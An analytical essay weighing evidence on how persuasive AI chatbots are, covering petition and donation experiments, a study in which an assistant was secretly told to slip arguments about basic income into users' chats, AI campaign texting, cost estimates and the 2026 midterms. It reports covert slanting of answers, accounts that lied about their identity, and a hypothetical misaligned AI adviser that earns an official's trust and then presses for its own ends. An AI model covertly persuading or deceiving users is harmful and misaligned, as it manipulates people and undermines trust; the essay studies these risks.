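Conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They therefore led between one in eight and one in five people to act differently, compared with one in 6,000 for a display ad that breaks even. But a signature is much easier to obtain than a purchase, and everyone in the treatment group had spent several minutes on the subject.

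The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported it. A chatbot can apparently get sympathisers to act without persuading them of anything new, much as an ad can remind a regular customer to visit a shop.

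Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, and conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. This evidence is suggestive, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. In the second, all eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, and a real correlation would be hard to detect with so little variation. It is safer to conclude that the choice of strategy mattered much less for signing than for opinions.

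Donations are a stricter test, since they cost people money. In the contest with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

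These sums are tiny. Participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received, and could lose at most £1. The canvassers' firm had raised an average of about £36 per donor in its work for Save the Children. Being three times as good at obtaining pennies doesn't show that the AI would be better at obtaining £36 or a monthly payment. The petition study offered some people larger bonuses, of £2 or £4, and there the conversation raised donations by only 12 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues call their donation test low-stakes. When they gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much the participants donated.

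The experiments rule out the idea that people merely tell researchers what they want to hear, because some participants gave up real money and many more handed over an email address. We still have no comparable evidence on higher-stakes decisions, such as changing a vote on election day or giving up a month's savings.

### How much of premise 3 survives

For acceptance, premise 3 is closer to the truth than one might expect. A recent model is perhaps one and a half to two times as persuasive as a campaign ad that people watch in full, and its effects fade about as fast. Both are good at changing opinions about unfamiliar policies and bad at changing opinions about famous politicians. Experiments on ads are therefore a sensible place to look when forecasting how a new topic will affect AI persuasion.

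This supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because ads that people watch in full can be quite persuasive about policies. A chatbot with the same strengths will therefore have a substantial immediate effect on many subjects, if someone takes the time to talk to it.

Of the features that distinguish a chatbot from an ad, the amount of relevant material it can supply has the best evidence behind it, followed by post-training. Personalisation has mattered little so far, but the models in these experiments were given only a few demographic details and perhaps a paragraph of the person's reasoning, and had one conversation in which to use them. Barnes worried about a companion that had talked with someone for months and earned their trust. We can infer very little about how persuasive such a companion would be from a 0.4-point gain when a model is given a stranger's age and party.

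## How often persuasive conversations happen outside experiments

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. In ordinary life someone has to raise the subject first, so AI persuasion could still be like advertising and seldom get anyone's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both whether AI arguments reach people and whether they persuade them in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers gave people an AI assistant for everyday use and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them.

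### Eight weeks of covert argument

The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday conversations about jobs and money. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for about four weeks before the main experiment so that they would come to know and trust it.

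The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant that practised covert persuasion by adding its arguments to conversations about something else. It argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. The researchers told it to wait for a natural opening and make the case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people had the same assistant without these instructions. The last 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that practised overt persuasion by openly trying to change their view. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations on any subject.

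At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. Opinions in the covert group moved 0.034 SD towards the assistant's side, compared with the other two groups. The single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of the questions, on paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

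The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no clear effect. The estimate is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which matches the effect of one campaign ad on opinions of a presidential candidate in Coppock and colleagues' surveys. But opinions of candidates are much harder to change, so the covert assistant was less persuasive than the match suggests.

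### Where the tenfold difference comes from

An obvious explanation is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group, though it sometimes hedged instead of taking a side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group made them 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side at least once.

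That figure lets us separate the two steps, as in the tram example. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.067 SD among those reached. Velez and colleagues' own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD.

| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation | Overt ÷ covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | 51% | 100% | about 2 |
| Effect among those reached | 0.068 SD | 0.36 SD | about 5 |
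| Effect on the whole group | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD | about 10 |

Compared with the overt chatbot, the assistant's effect was therefore smaller by a factor of about two because it didn't reach everyone, and by a further factor of about five because its message was weaker. If the assistant had reached everyone with the same brief arguments, its effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD, still only a fifth of the overt chatbot's. If it had reached the same half of the group but persuaded them as well as the overt chatbot did, its effect would have been about 0.18 SD. This experiment is therefore not evidence that exposure is the only obstacle to AI persuasion.

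The factor of five is uncertain because the confidence interval for the effect among those reached runs from zero to 0.136 SD. At the upper end, the factor would be 2.6, not much more than the factor for delivery. Near the lower end, it would be far higher than five.

One reason for the weaker effect is that the covert assistant wrote less about basic income. Its sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade largely through the amount of relevant material they supply. But people who saw the covert assistant argue its side did so in 2.7 conversations on average, so they may have read around 150 words in total over several weeks. The difference in total length is therefore smaller than the difference per conversation.

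Fading is probably another reason, because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. For people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect among those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. If that comparison is sound, fading accounts for a factor of about two and the brevity of the message for most of the rest. The comparison isn't randomised, though, because people chose when to talk about money.

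The overt effect would have faded too. In the studies in the previous section, 36% to 57% of a conversation's effect remained after four or five weeks. At those rates, the overt effect would fall from 0.36 SD to between 0.13 and 0.20 SD, which is four to six times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

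The experiment provides little evidence about whether more covert conversations would have persuaded people more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The first group was no more persuaded than the second. But if every such conversation had added the same small amount, the expected difference between the groups would have been only about 0.03 SD, too small for this test to detect.

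There were also more openings than the low exposure suggests. The researchers classified about 18 of each person's conversations during the experiment as ones in which the assistant could have raised basic income. It did so in 11% of them, though some of the other openings may have been too awkward to use. In tests before launch, on messages from users' earlier conversations, the assistant had raised the topic 23% to 30% of the time, compared with 3.4% of conversations in live use. Those earlier conversations included paid tasks such as researching economic data, which may explain part of the drop.

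### What users noticed

A company that wanted a larger effect could tell its assistant to argue more often or at greater length, but users might notice. Some noticed even this restrained version. People in the covert group were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

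These reactions were mild. People in the covert group trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages. But they were paid to use it, so their unchanged use during the study is weak evidence of whether paying customers would stay. The overt chatbot provoked much stronger reactions. People rated it 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD higher for bias.

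Velez and colleagues also took 437 messages that had opened covert conversations and generated new replies to them under the overt instructions. A scoring model that predicts which replies people like rated the overt replies 0.41 SD lower. Real users might react differently, but the test supports the idea that persuading people more forcefully makes an assistant less pleasant to use.

Effects outside the experiment could be smaller or larger. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which minds should be easy to change, paid people to keep talking, and added features that steered them towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But a determined company could use post-training rather than a paragraph of instructions to make its model more persuasive, or could feed it biased sources. It would also have users who had relied on its assistant for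 years. And the participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

Fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled, and those who did were more likely to be Democrats and voted more often than registered voters in general. Velez and colleagues note that politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade, so other users might have changed their views more.

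### How often people raise politics themselves

The covert assistant had to change the subject to argue for its position. A chatbot has a much better opportunity to persuade when the user asks about politics, and Anthropic has data on how often Americans ask its chatbot, Claude, about politics.

| Period in 2026 | Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics | about 0.5% |
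| One week in late September | Touching on politics or social issues | 5.75% |
| The same week | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same week | Asking whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Election Day, November | Touching on politics | about 10% |
| Election Day, November | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

The spring figure comes from the Free Systems newsletter's *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), which defined politics more narrowly and ranked it 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives the September figures, from a sample of 250,000 conversations, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the Election Day figures. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) cites a Pew survey that found about half of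 American adults now use chatbots. Most of them probably use other companies' products, so Claude's users may not be typical.

Political use looks rarer as a share of conversations than as a share of people. In the basic income experiment, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections. But participants averaged 64 conversations each over the eight weeks, so there was nearly one election conversation for every two people. Many people had none, and some probably had several. If participants had asked for voting advice at the rate measured for Claude in September, at most about one in 150 would have done so.

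When people have these conversations matters more than how often they have them on average. The share of Claude conversations about elections or voting rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. Primaries had a smaller effect in the spring, raising the share of political conversations by about 20% in the states that held them in May. People therefore consult chatbots about elections most when they are about to vote, which leaves little time for any effect to fade. In the studies of campaign contact, early persuasion had often disappeared by the election.

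Most of these users want information. Only 3% of the political conversations in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation. Information can still persuade, as the experiments on facts and evidence showed, and McQue reports that some chatbots recommend candidates. But the chatbots in those experiments argued for one side for several minutes, which is different from explaining where two candidates stand on housing.

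### When the campaign texts first

Campaigns can start conversations with voters themselves. In the 2026 midterms, a growing number used AI to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, did so even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

Reply rates are low. Before Wisconsin's supreme court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if every reply had led to a full conversation, and one in five conversations had won Taylor a vote, the texts would have gained her about 2,000 votes.

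Companies that sell AI texting report higher rates. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a partner at Vector Political says that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, between one in 200 and one in 50 people have a long conversation. But the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both sets of figures may be right if each person received several texts. According to another vendor's figures, reported by TelcoNews, nearly 71,000 texts had a 2% response rate and brought in 115 contributions, or about one per 600 texts. Many of the donors were presumably supporters already.

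AI does little to get voters to answer the first text, which is the step that limits these campaigns. A Republican strategist told Javaid that a human nearly always writes and sends that text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. It can then reply within 30 seconds, in any language, to thousands of people at once. But the first text arrives among the other campaign texts that voters have learned to ignore. One voter in Cleveland said she got up to five a day and couldn't tell who was sending them.

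If AI makes texting cheaper, campaigns may send more texts and reply rates may fall further. Texting already seems to produce persuasive conversations no more often than the 2% estimated for canvassers, though each attempt costs much less.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chatbots may still be a good investment even if they reach few people, because display ads also fail nearly every time and can still be profitable. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot could persuade one voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people into a conversation, compared with $100 for an ordinary campaign ad. They divided the cost of each contact by the share of people it persuades.

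| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat with someone who clicked an ad on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat with a paid Prolific participant | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The 5-point figure comes from Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, in which the effects of the chatbot and the three-minute video had each fallen to roughly that size after about a month. They applied the figure unchanged to the chatbot but used only a hundredth of it for the ad, because people pay less attention to ads outside surveys. That 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign professionals they had asked how much of a survey effect would remain on YouTube. The estimates ranged up to 60%,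 with a median of 14%.

This choice determines which method is cheaper. With their figures, the cost of persuading one voter by ad is $1 divided by the share of the survey effect that survives. That is $100 at 1% and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. The ad is cheaper than the chatbot if more than about 2% survives. The comparison of presidential ads in surveys and on Facebook suggested that 2% to 5% survives, which would put the cost at $20 to $50. Chen and colleagues also used a high-end ad price of $50 per thousand showings, which political professionals reported for the 2024 election, whereas Google's own data gave $2.70 to $8.10.

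Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may also overstate the chatbot's effect, since Prolific participants seemed more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. And they counted anyone who typed at least one message as having had a full conversation. In the trial that offered $1, only 73 of the 102 people who typed a message wrote a second one. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

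Newer models would bring the cost down. If they persuade 1.4 to 2.3 times as many people as an ad, and keep that advantage over the following month, the range becomes about $21 to $53. This is almost the same as the $20 to $50 for the ad, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either method. (In both cases "persuaded" means that someone supports a policy they would otherwise not have supported. Changing a vote for president would cost far more.)

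Cheaper computing would hardly change the result, because running the model cost about five cents per conversation, while finding someone to talk to cost between $2 and $4. Prolific also has only about 110,000 active American users, so even if all of them took part, only about 5,500 voters would be persuaded. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of $1 and 73 (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages, the same rate as for the texts in Wisconsin. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 people, and they add that ads from anyone other than a university might do worse.

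### What could loosen the limit

All these figures describe persuaders who have to find an audience. That difficulty would matter much less if people came to the persuader, as they have begun to do for voting advice. Anthropic found that requests for help choosing how to vote were much more common in contests with little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many of these contests have no party labels, and campaign contact works best in contests without them. People who consult an adviser on their way to vote are therefore willing to listen and open to persuasion, and the advice has almost no time to lose its effect.

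A reader commenting on the Free Systems analysis argued that people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may influence them more than the same information would influence someone who hadn't asked. Nobody in the basic income experiment had asked to hear about basic income, so its 0.068 SD effect is a poor guide to how much answers influence people who do ask.

The persuader still has to control the answer. A chatbot's developer can do that, but Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could detect it by regularly asking the same questions and checking whether the answers change. Such audits should work well for a national issue, but a bias confined to a few judicial races in one state would be harder to find because auditors would have to think to ask about those races.

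Assistants that act for their users could change both steps. If someone tells an assistant to order printer paper, a paper company needs to influence the assistant's choice rather than persuade the buyer. People already delegate some official paperwork. In the spring data, Claude prepared a document or took an action in about half of the conversations about government filings. Voting is harder to delegate, but *AI and Voter Engagement*, an essay on Schneier on Security, describes a possible future in which personal assistants pass a campaign's appeals on to their users' friends. A message from a friend should get more attention than a text from a stranger, but that advantage may fade if everyone's assistant sends such messages. Assistants could also reduce delivery by screening out campaign messages before anyone reads them.

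Companion chatbots have their users' attention for hours and may also have their trust, but there is little evidence on how trust affects persuasion. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Average trust in the assistant had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first weeks, so participants' relationships with it were far from the kind that worried Barnes. A companion could mention a subject far more often than a work assistant, but users who value the friendship might resent being lobbied and leave.

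Finally, companies and campaigns can try to get into a chatbot's answers, by paying for a mention or by shaping the sources it draws on. Velez and colleagues ran a similar trial, although nobody was selling anything. In the weeks before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant secretly made the case that social media is good for mental health. It steered web searches towards favourable studies, cited those, and didn't bring up harms unprompted. The other half got a balanced account.

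The slanted answers moved opinions by 0.17 SD, two and a half times the effect among those reached in the main experiment. The topics differ and the trial was not preregistered, but the result suggests that a hidden agenda can be fairly persuasive when the conversation is already about the subject of that agenda. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to an uncertain 0.03 SD after about nine weeks.

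The slant affected some answers much more than others:

| Statement | Shift towards the favourable view |
|---|---|
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | 0.19 SD |
| Too much social media harms young people's mental health | 0.18 SD |
| Social media does more good than harm for mental health | 0.07 SD |
| Children under 16 should be banned from social media | 0.05 SD, possibly chance |

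People changed their beliefs about the evidence more than their overall judgement, and barely changed their view of what the government should do. The shift in their belief about scientists was also the most durable, with about 0.10 SD remaining eight weeks after the first measurement. An advertiser would need the influence to lead to a purchase, but this trial didn't measure behaviour.

Paid mentions would have an advantage over banner ads because they would appear in text the user had asked for and was reading. They would also have the same problem as eBay's search ads. Someone who asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy is about to buy running shoes, and may already favour the brand that paid for the mention. To find out how many sales the mentions caused, advertisers would need to show a randomly chosen group of users the same answers without them.

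## What forecast the evidence supports

The tram example split persuasion into delivery and acceptance. To forecast how far a use of AI will move a whole population, it helps to split those two steps into five factors that a forecaster can estimate separately:

shift = share reached × share who converse × effect per conversation × share that lasts × share that becomes behaviour

In an election, the share reached is the part of the electorate that gets the message or uses the chatbot. The share who converse is the part of that group who discuss the subject. The effect per conversation is the change in their stated support just afterwards, in percentage points. The last two factors are how much of that change remains when people decide, and how much of the remainder turns into votes.

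The total effect on votes can be tiny even if no single factor is, because the factors multiply. Suppose a message reaches 20% of voters, and 5% of those reached have a conversation. The conversations raise support among these people by 10 percentage points, half of that gain lasts, and half of what lasts becomes votes. The overall shift is then 0.025 percentage points, or one voter in 4,000.

Experiments on ads and campaign contact are good evidence of how many people an AI's message will reach and how many will respond, because it competes for the same attention. They are partial evidence of how much of its effect will last and carry over into behaviour. They can also help forecasters rank topics by how hard it is to change people's minds, but estimating how persuasive a conversation is requires experiments with chatbots.

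The formula treats people who don't talk to the AI as unaffected, so it leaves out the effect of users repeating the argument to friends. If both sides use AI, each side's shift needs a separate calculation, and the two shifts partly cancel.

### Two worked cases

In the first case, a campaign uses AI to text voters before a low-profile statewide election, such as Wisconsin's supreme court race. The group Wisconsin Public Radio reported on texted about a quarter of the state's adults, and 0.9% of them replied. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If only exchanges that long count as conversations, 0.2% to 0.3% of recipients had one, while one vendor's figures imply up to 2%. Reply rates may fall. Jessica Alter, whose non-profit helps Democrats with digital marketing, says in NPR's *Getting campaign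 text messages ahead of midterms?* that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

In the second case, which is hypothetical, a developer secretly slants its assistant's answers about one obscure ballot measure, and voters ask the assistant how to vote. Velez and colleagues describe a cruder, real episode from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

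The hardest input to estimate is how many users would ask a chatbot for voting advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters ask for such advice but not how many. At the rate measured for Claude in September, at most 0.7% of users would have asked for it over eight weeks. At the high end, Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. If half of voters use chatbots, that is 30% of chatbot users.

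A third figure falls in between. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week, or 5.2 million over eight weeks. Even if each question came from a different voter, those voters would make up about 5% of a midterm electorate of 110 million, or 9% of the chatbot users in it.

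The table gives a central estimate for each input, with a plausible range in brackets.

| Factor | Campaign texts | Slanted voting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 25% (10% to 50%) | 15% (5% to 50%) |
| Share who converse | 0.6% (0.2% to 2%) | 5% (0.7% to 30%) |
| Effect per conversation, in points | 5 (2 to 12) | 12 (5 to 30) |
| Share that lasts | 50% (30% to 90%) | 85% (70% to 100%) |
| Share that becomes behaviour | 50% (30% to 100%) | 70% (50% to 100%) |
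| **Shift, in points** | **0.002 (0.0003 to 0.012)** | **0.05 (0.005 to 0.6)** |

These inputs are judgements based on the studies, and other people would choose differently. For texting, the effect per conversation lies between chatbots' effects on presidential votes and their effects on policy opinions. The top of the range for voting advice is 30 points, which would be the effect if voters who would otherwise have split evenly asked for advice and three in five followed it. More of the effect of voting advice lasts because many people ask for it just before they vote.

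The ranges in the bottom row assume that each input has a 90% chance of falling within its range and that errors in different inputs are unrelated. Setting every input to its highest value would give 0.11 points for texting and 4.5 points for voting advice.

In a state with 2 million voters, the central estimates are about 40 votes for the texts and 1,000 for the slanted advice. The texting forecast is fairly safe, because even the most favourable inputs yield only about 2,200 votes. The forecast for voting advice is much less certain, and it assumes that a developer slants the answers. An unconditional forecast would be this number multiplied by the chance that a developer tries this and escapes detection. Honest advice could still teach voters a lot without favouring a side. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 used a chatbot that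 discussed the parties' positions on each user's own priorities. The chatbot had large effects on what they knew.

### Which input matters most

In both cases, the share of people who converse is the largest source of uncertainty. Taking logarithms turns the product of the five inputs into a sum, so their variances add and each input's contribution can be calculated. The share who converse accounts for 39% of the variance for texting and 61% for voting advice. The effect per conversation, which most experiments on AI persuasion measure, accounts for 23% for texting and 14% for voting advice.

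Better data on what share of people ask for voting advice would improve the forecast more than another persuasion experiment would. If we knew that share exactly, the range for slanted advice would narrow from 0.005–0.6 points to about 0.01–0.24. If we instead knew the exact effect per conversation, the range would narrow only to about 0.006–0.5.

The effect per conversation is less certain than the small margins of error in survey experiments suggest. In the experiment on basic income, one overt conversation moved registered voters by 0.36 SD. Velez and colleagues also ran a survey experiment on the same topic with Prolific participants, where the effect was 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. A forecast based only on such participants could be too high by a factor of about two, perhaps because regular survey-takers read more carefully or hold weaker views. Estimates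 of how many people converse vary more, by a factor of ten for texting and more than 40 for voting advice.

### Where advertising is a good comparison

How much weight to give the record of advertising depends on the use of AI in question.

| Use of AI | Fit with advertising | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made ads, posts from fake accounts, opening texts | Good | Brief, unsolicited and easy to ignore |
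| Covert mentions in chats about something else | Fairly good | Brief and unsolicited, but in text the user is reading |
| AI summaries above search results | Partial | Brief, but the user asked a question |
| Long conversations the user has invited | Poor | The user is already paying attention |
| Months of reliance on one assistant | Very poor | Trust and repetition could matter more than any one message |
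| Persuading one official or employee | Very poor | A single success may be enough |

Foreign influence operations belong in the top row. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, as Tadepalli notes. Many operators could produce as much text as they liked but had no audience to reply to their posts, so they had ChatGPT write the replies.

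The number of natural openings for covert mentions varies widely by subject. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 4.5% of conversations were about everyday money and work, 0.3% were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion. A company that wanted its assistant to slip in arguments about abortion would find about a hundredth as many openings as a company with an economic message.

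Search summaries could reach more voters than chatbots do. In the poll that Higher Ground Labs reported, 62% of voters said they would use Google search, which now shows AI-written summaries above the results. But a summary is closer to a static message than to a conversation, so its effect on each reader is probably smaller than a chatbot's.

The best field evidence on invited arguments comes from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and ask others to change it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there written by GPT-4o. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that these accounts were at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users in changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't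 have to find people willing to hear them. The accounts also lied about who they were (one posed as a trauma counsellor), so their success doesn't show what honest arguments could do.

For the last two rows of the table, the thing to forecast is the probability of at least one success and the damage it would do, not the average effect. Suppose an AI tries to get a password from each of 100 employees and has a 1% chance of success with each. It fails with almost everyone, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the success rate were instead one in 6,000, as it is for a display ad that breaks even, the chance would be under 2%.

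Months of relying on an AI's advice could also make people easier for it to persuade. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical state official who ignores an AI adviser's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the political damage. The official learns to listen when the AI objects. Later the AI presses for a decision that serves its own ends, and by then even a careful person would have good reasons to trust it. No advertising experiment has tested a request that follows months of useful advice, so the measured weakness of ads is almost no evidence about whether this would work.

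### Canvassing, sales and fraud

Other reference classes fit some of these uses better. Canvassing is the closest match for an unsolicited political conversation. It suggests an effect near zero in a partisan general election and perhaps ten points or so in a primary. But a canvasser speaks to each voter for a few minutes and rarely comes back, while an assistant is available every day.

Sales are a closer comparison for AI persuasion when the customer starts the conversation. Firms can also see which salespeople close the most deals, so sales techniques have had more chance to improve than a brand's television ads. But it is hard to tell how much of a sale, in a car showroom for example, is due to persuasion.

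Fraud is a better comparison than advertising when a few successes could do most of the harm. A fraudster can contact thousands of strangers, drop those who don't answer and spend weeks on the few who do. Suppose one person in 10,000 loses $50,000. The average loss among everyone contacted is $5, and the standardised effect is 0.01 SD, not much larger than that of a retailer's display ads. An experiment that reported only the average would make the fraud look as weak as advertising. The labour of these long conversations limits the fraudster, and AI makes that labour cheap.

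Forecasters should choose a reference class that fits their question. Evidence on campaign contact is the right starting point for predicting whether AI texts will swing a Senate race. To predict whether a companion app will empty some users' bank accounts, forecasters should start with evidence on fraud and look at the worst-affected users instead of the mean.

### What the 2026 midterms can reveal

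Tadepalli uses the midterms to argue that AI persuasion's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli reasons that if those ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

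Most of this money paid for ads, so the result is weak evidence about conversations. It is also weak evidence about the ads, because election results are too noisy to reveal an effect of the likely size. The earlier study of television advertising estimated about six net votes per $1,000. At that rate, $187 million would yield 1.1 million net votes, and subtracting the Democrats' share would leave Republicans about 0.9 million ahead. In an electorate of 110 million, that is 0.8 points of margin. Most of that effect would come from advertising itself, whether people or AI made the ads. If AI made the ads 50% more effective, roughly the largest gain in the tests of clicks, it would add about 0.4 points.

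Suppose polls typically miss by three points in either direction for reasons unrelated to AI. A four-point miss in the Democrats' favour would be only 1.2 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it had given Republicans 0.4 points, so, like the null result from a small advertising experiment, it should hardly change anyone's mind. But the same miss would be 37 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it had given Republicans five points. The midterms are therefore strong evidence against a landslide caused by AI-made ads. This calculation assumes the polls had captured none of the gain, but they would have captured some of it if the ads had been changing minds for months.

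The AI texting campaigns did involve conversations, but by the calculation above, they would add perhaps 40 votes in a state with 2 million voters, even if each conversation had a substantial effect. Tadepalli is right that such campaigns have had no visible influence, and that this is because people don't have to listen. The election results can't show whether the conversations persuaded the people who did listen.

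Tadepalli also treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to evaluate. Getting a stranger's attention is arguably part of a persuader's skill, so failing to get it would be relevant to that test. However, people usually wrote the opening texts, so low reply rates are weak evidence of how well AI itself can attract attention.

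### Why informed observers disagree

Most people in this debate accept the experimental results but disagree about what follows from them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility closest to the sceptic's argument, that language models might add almost nothing to the best human messages because advertisers, campaigns and governments have worked on persuasion for so long. Newer models have since beaten campaign ads and expert debaters in experiments, which makes this harder to defend for conversations, though it remains plausible for short messages.

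In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including beneficial uses such as helping people quit smoking. The two worked cases support his forecast for campaign texts. The forecast is less secure for people who bring their own questions to a chatbot, because they have already given it their attention and may not have a view yet.

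Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion more broadly, to include deception, building relationships and starting movements. Linch's best guess in October 2026 was that AI's skill at persuasion in this broader sense fell between that of the median person and that of the median professional. This estimate relies more on a general impression of AI's effects in the world than on the experiments, which test a narrow skill in contrived conditions.

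General impressions are unreliable when the effects in question would be hard to see. Linch makes a better argument in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), noting that industries built on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office work has. Software firms, by contrast, adopted them very quickly. If chatbots were already better than professionals at the whole job of selling, firms that track each salesperson's results should have noticed.

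Political consulting fits this pattern. The American political consultants' trade association surveyed its members and found that 57% used AI daily, but most still used it for internal tasks such as drafting proposals and summarising research (AAPC, 2026). Slow adoption is only moderate evidence, though, because businesses can be slow to adopt something that works, just as many kept buying ads on their own names after eBay had shown that such ads could be worthless.

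Other people expect much more. In 2023, Altman predicted superhuman persuasion. Tadepalli reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overwhelm many people, possibly including him. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered the contest with expert debaters under the heading "Superpersuasion". It also discussed who should control such a capability, and warned that reserving it for governments could concentrate power in their hands.

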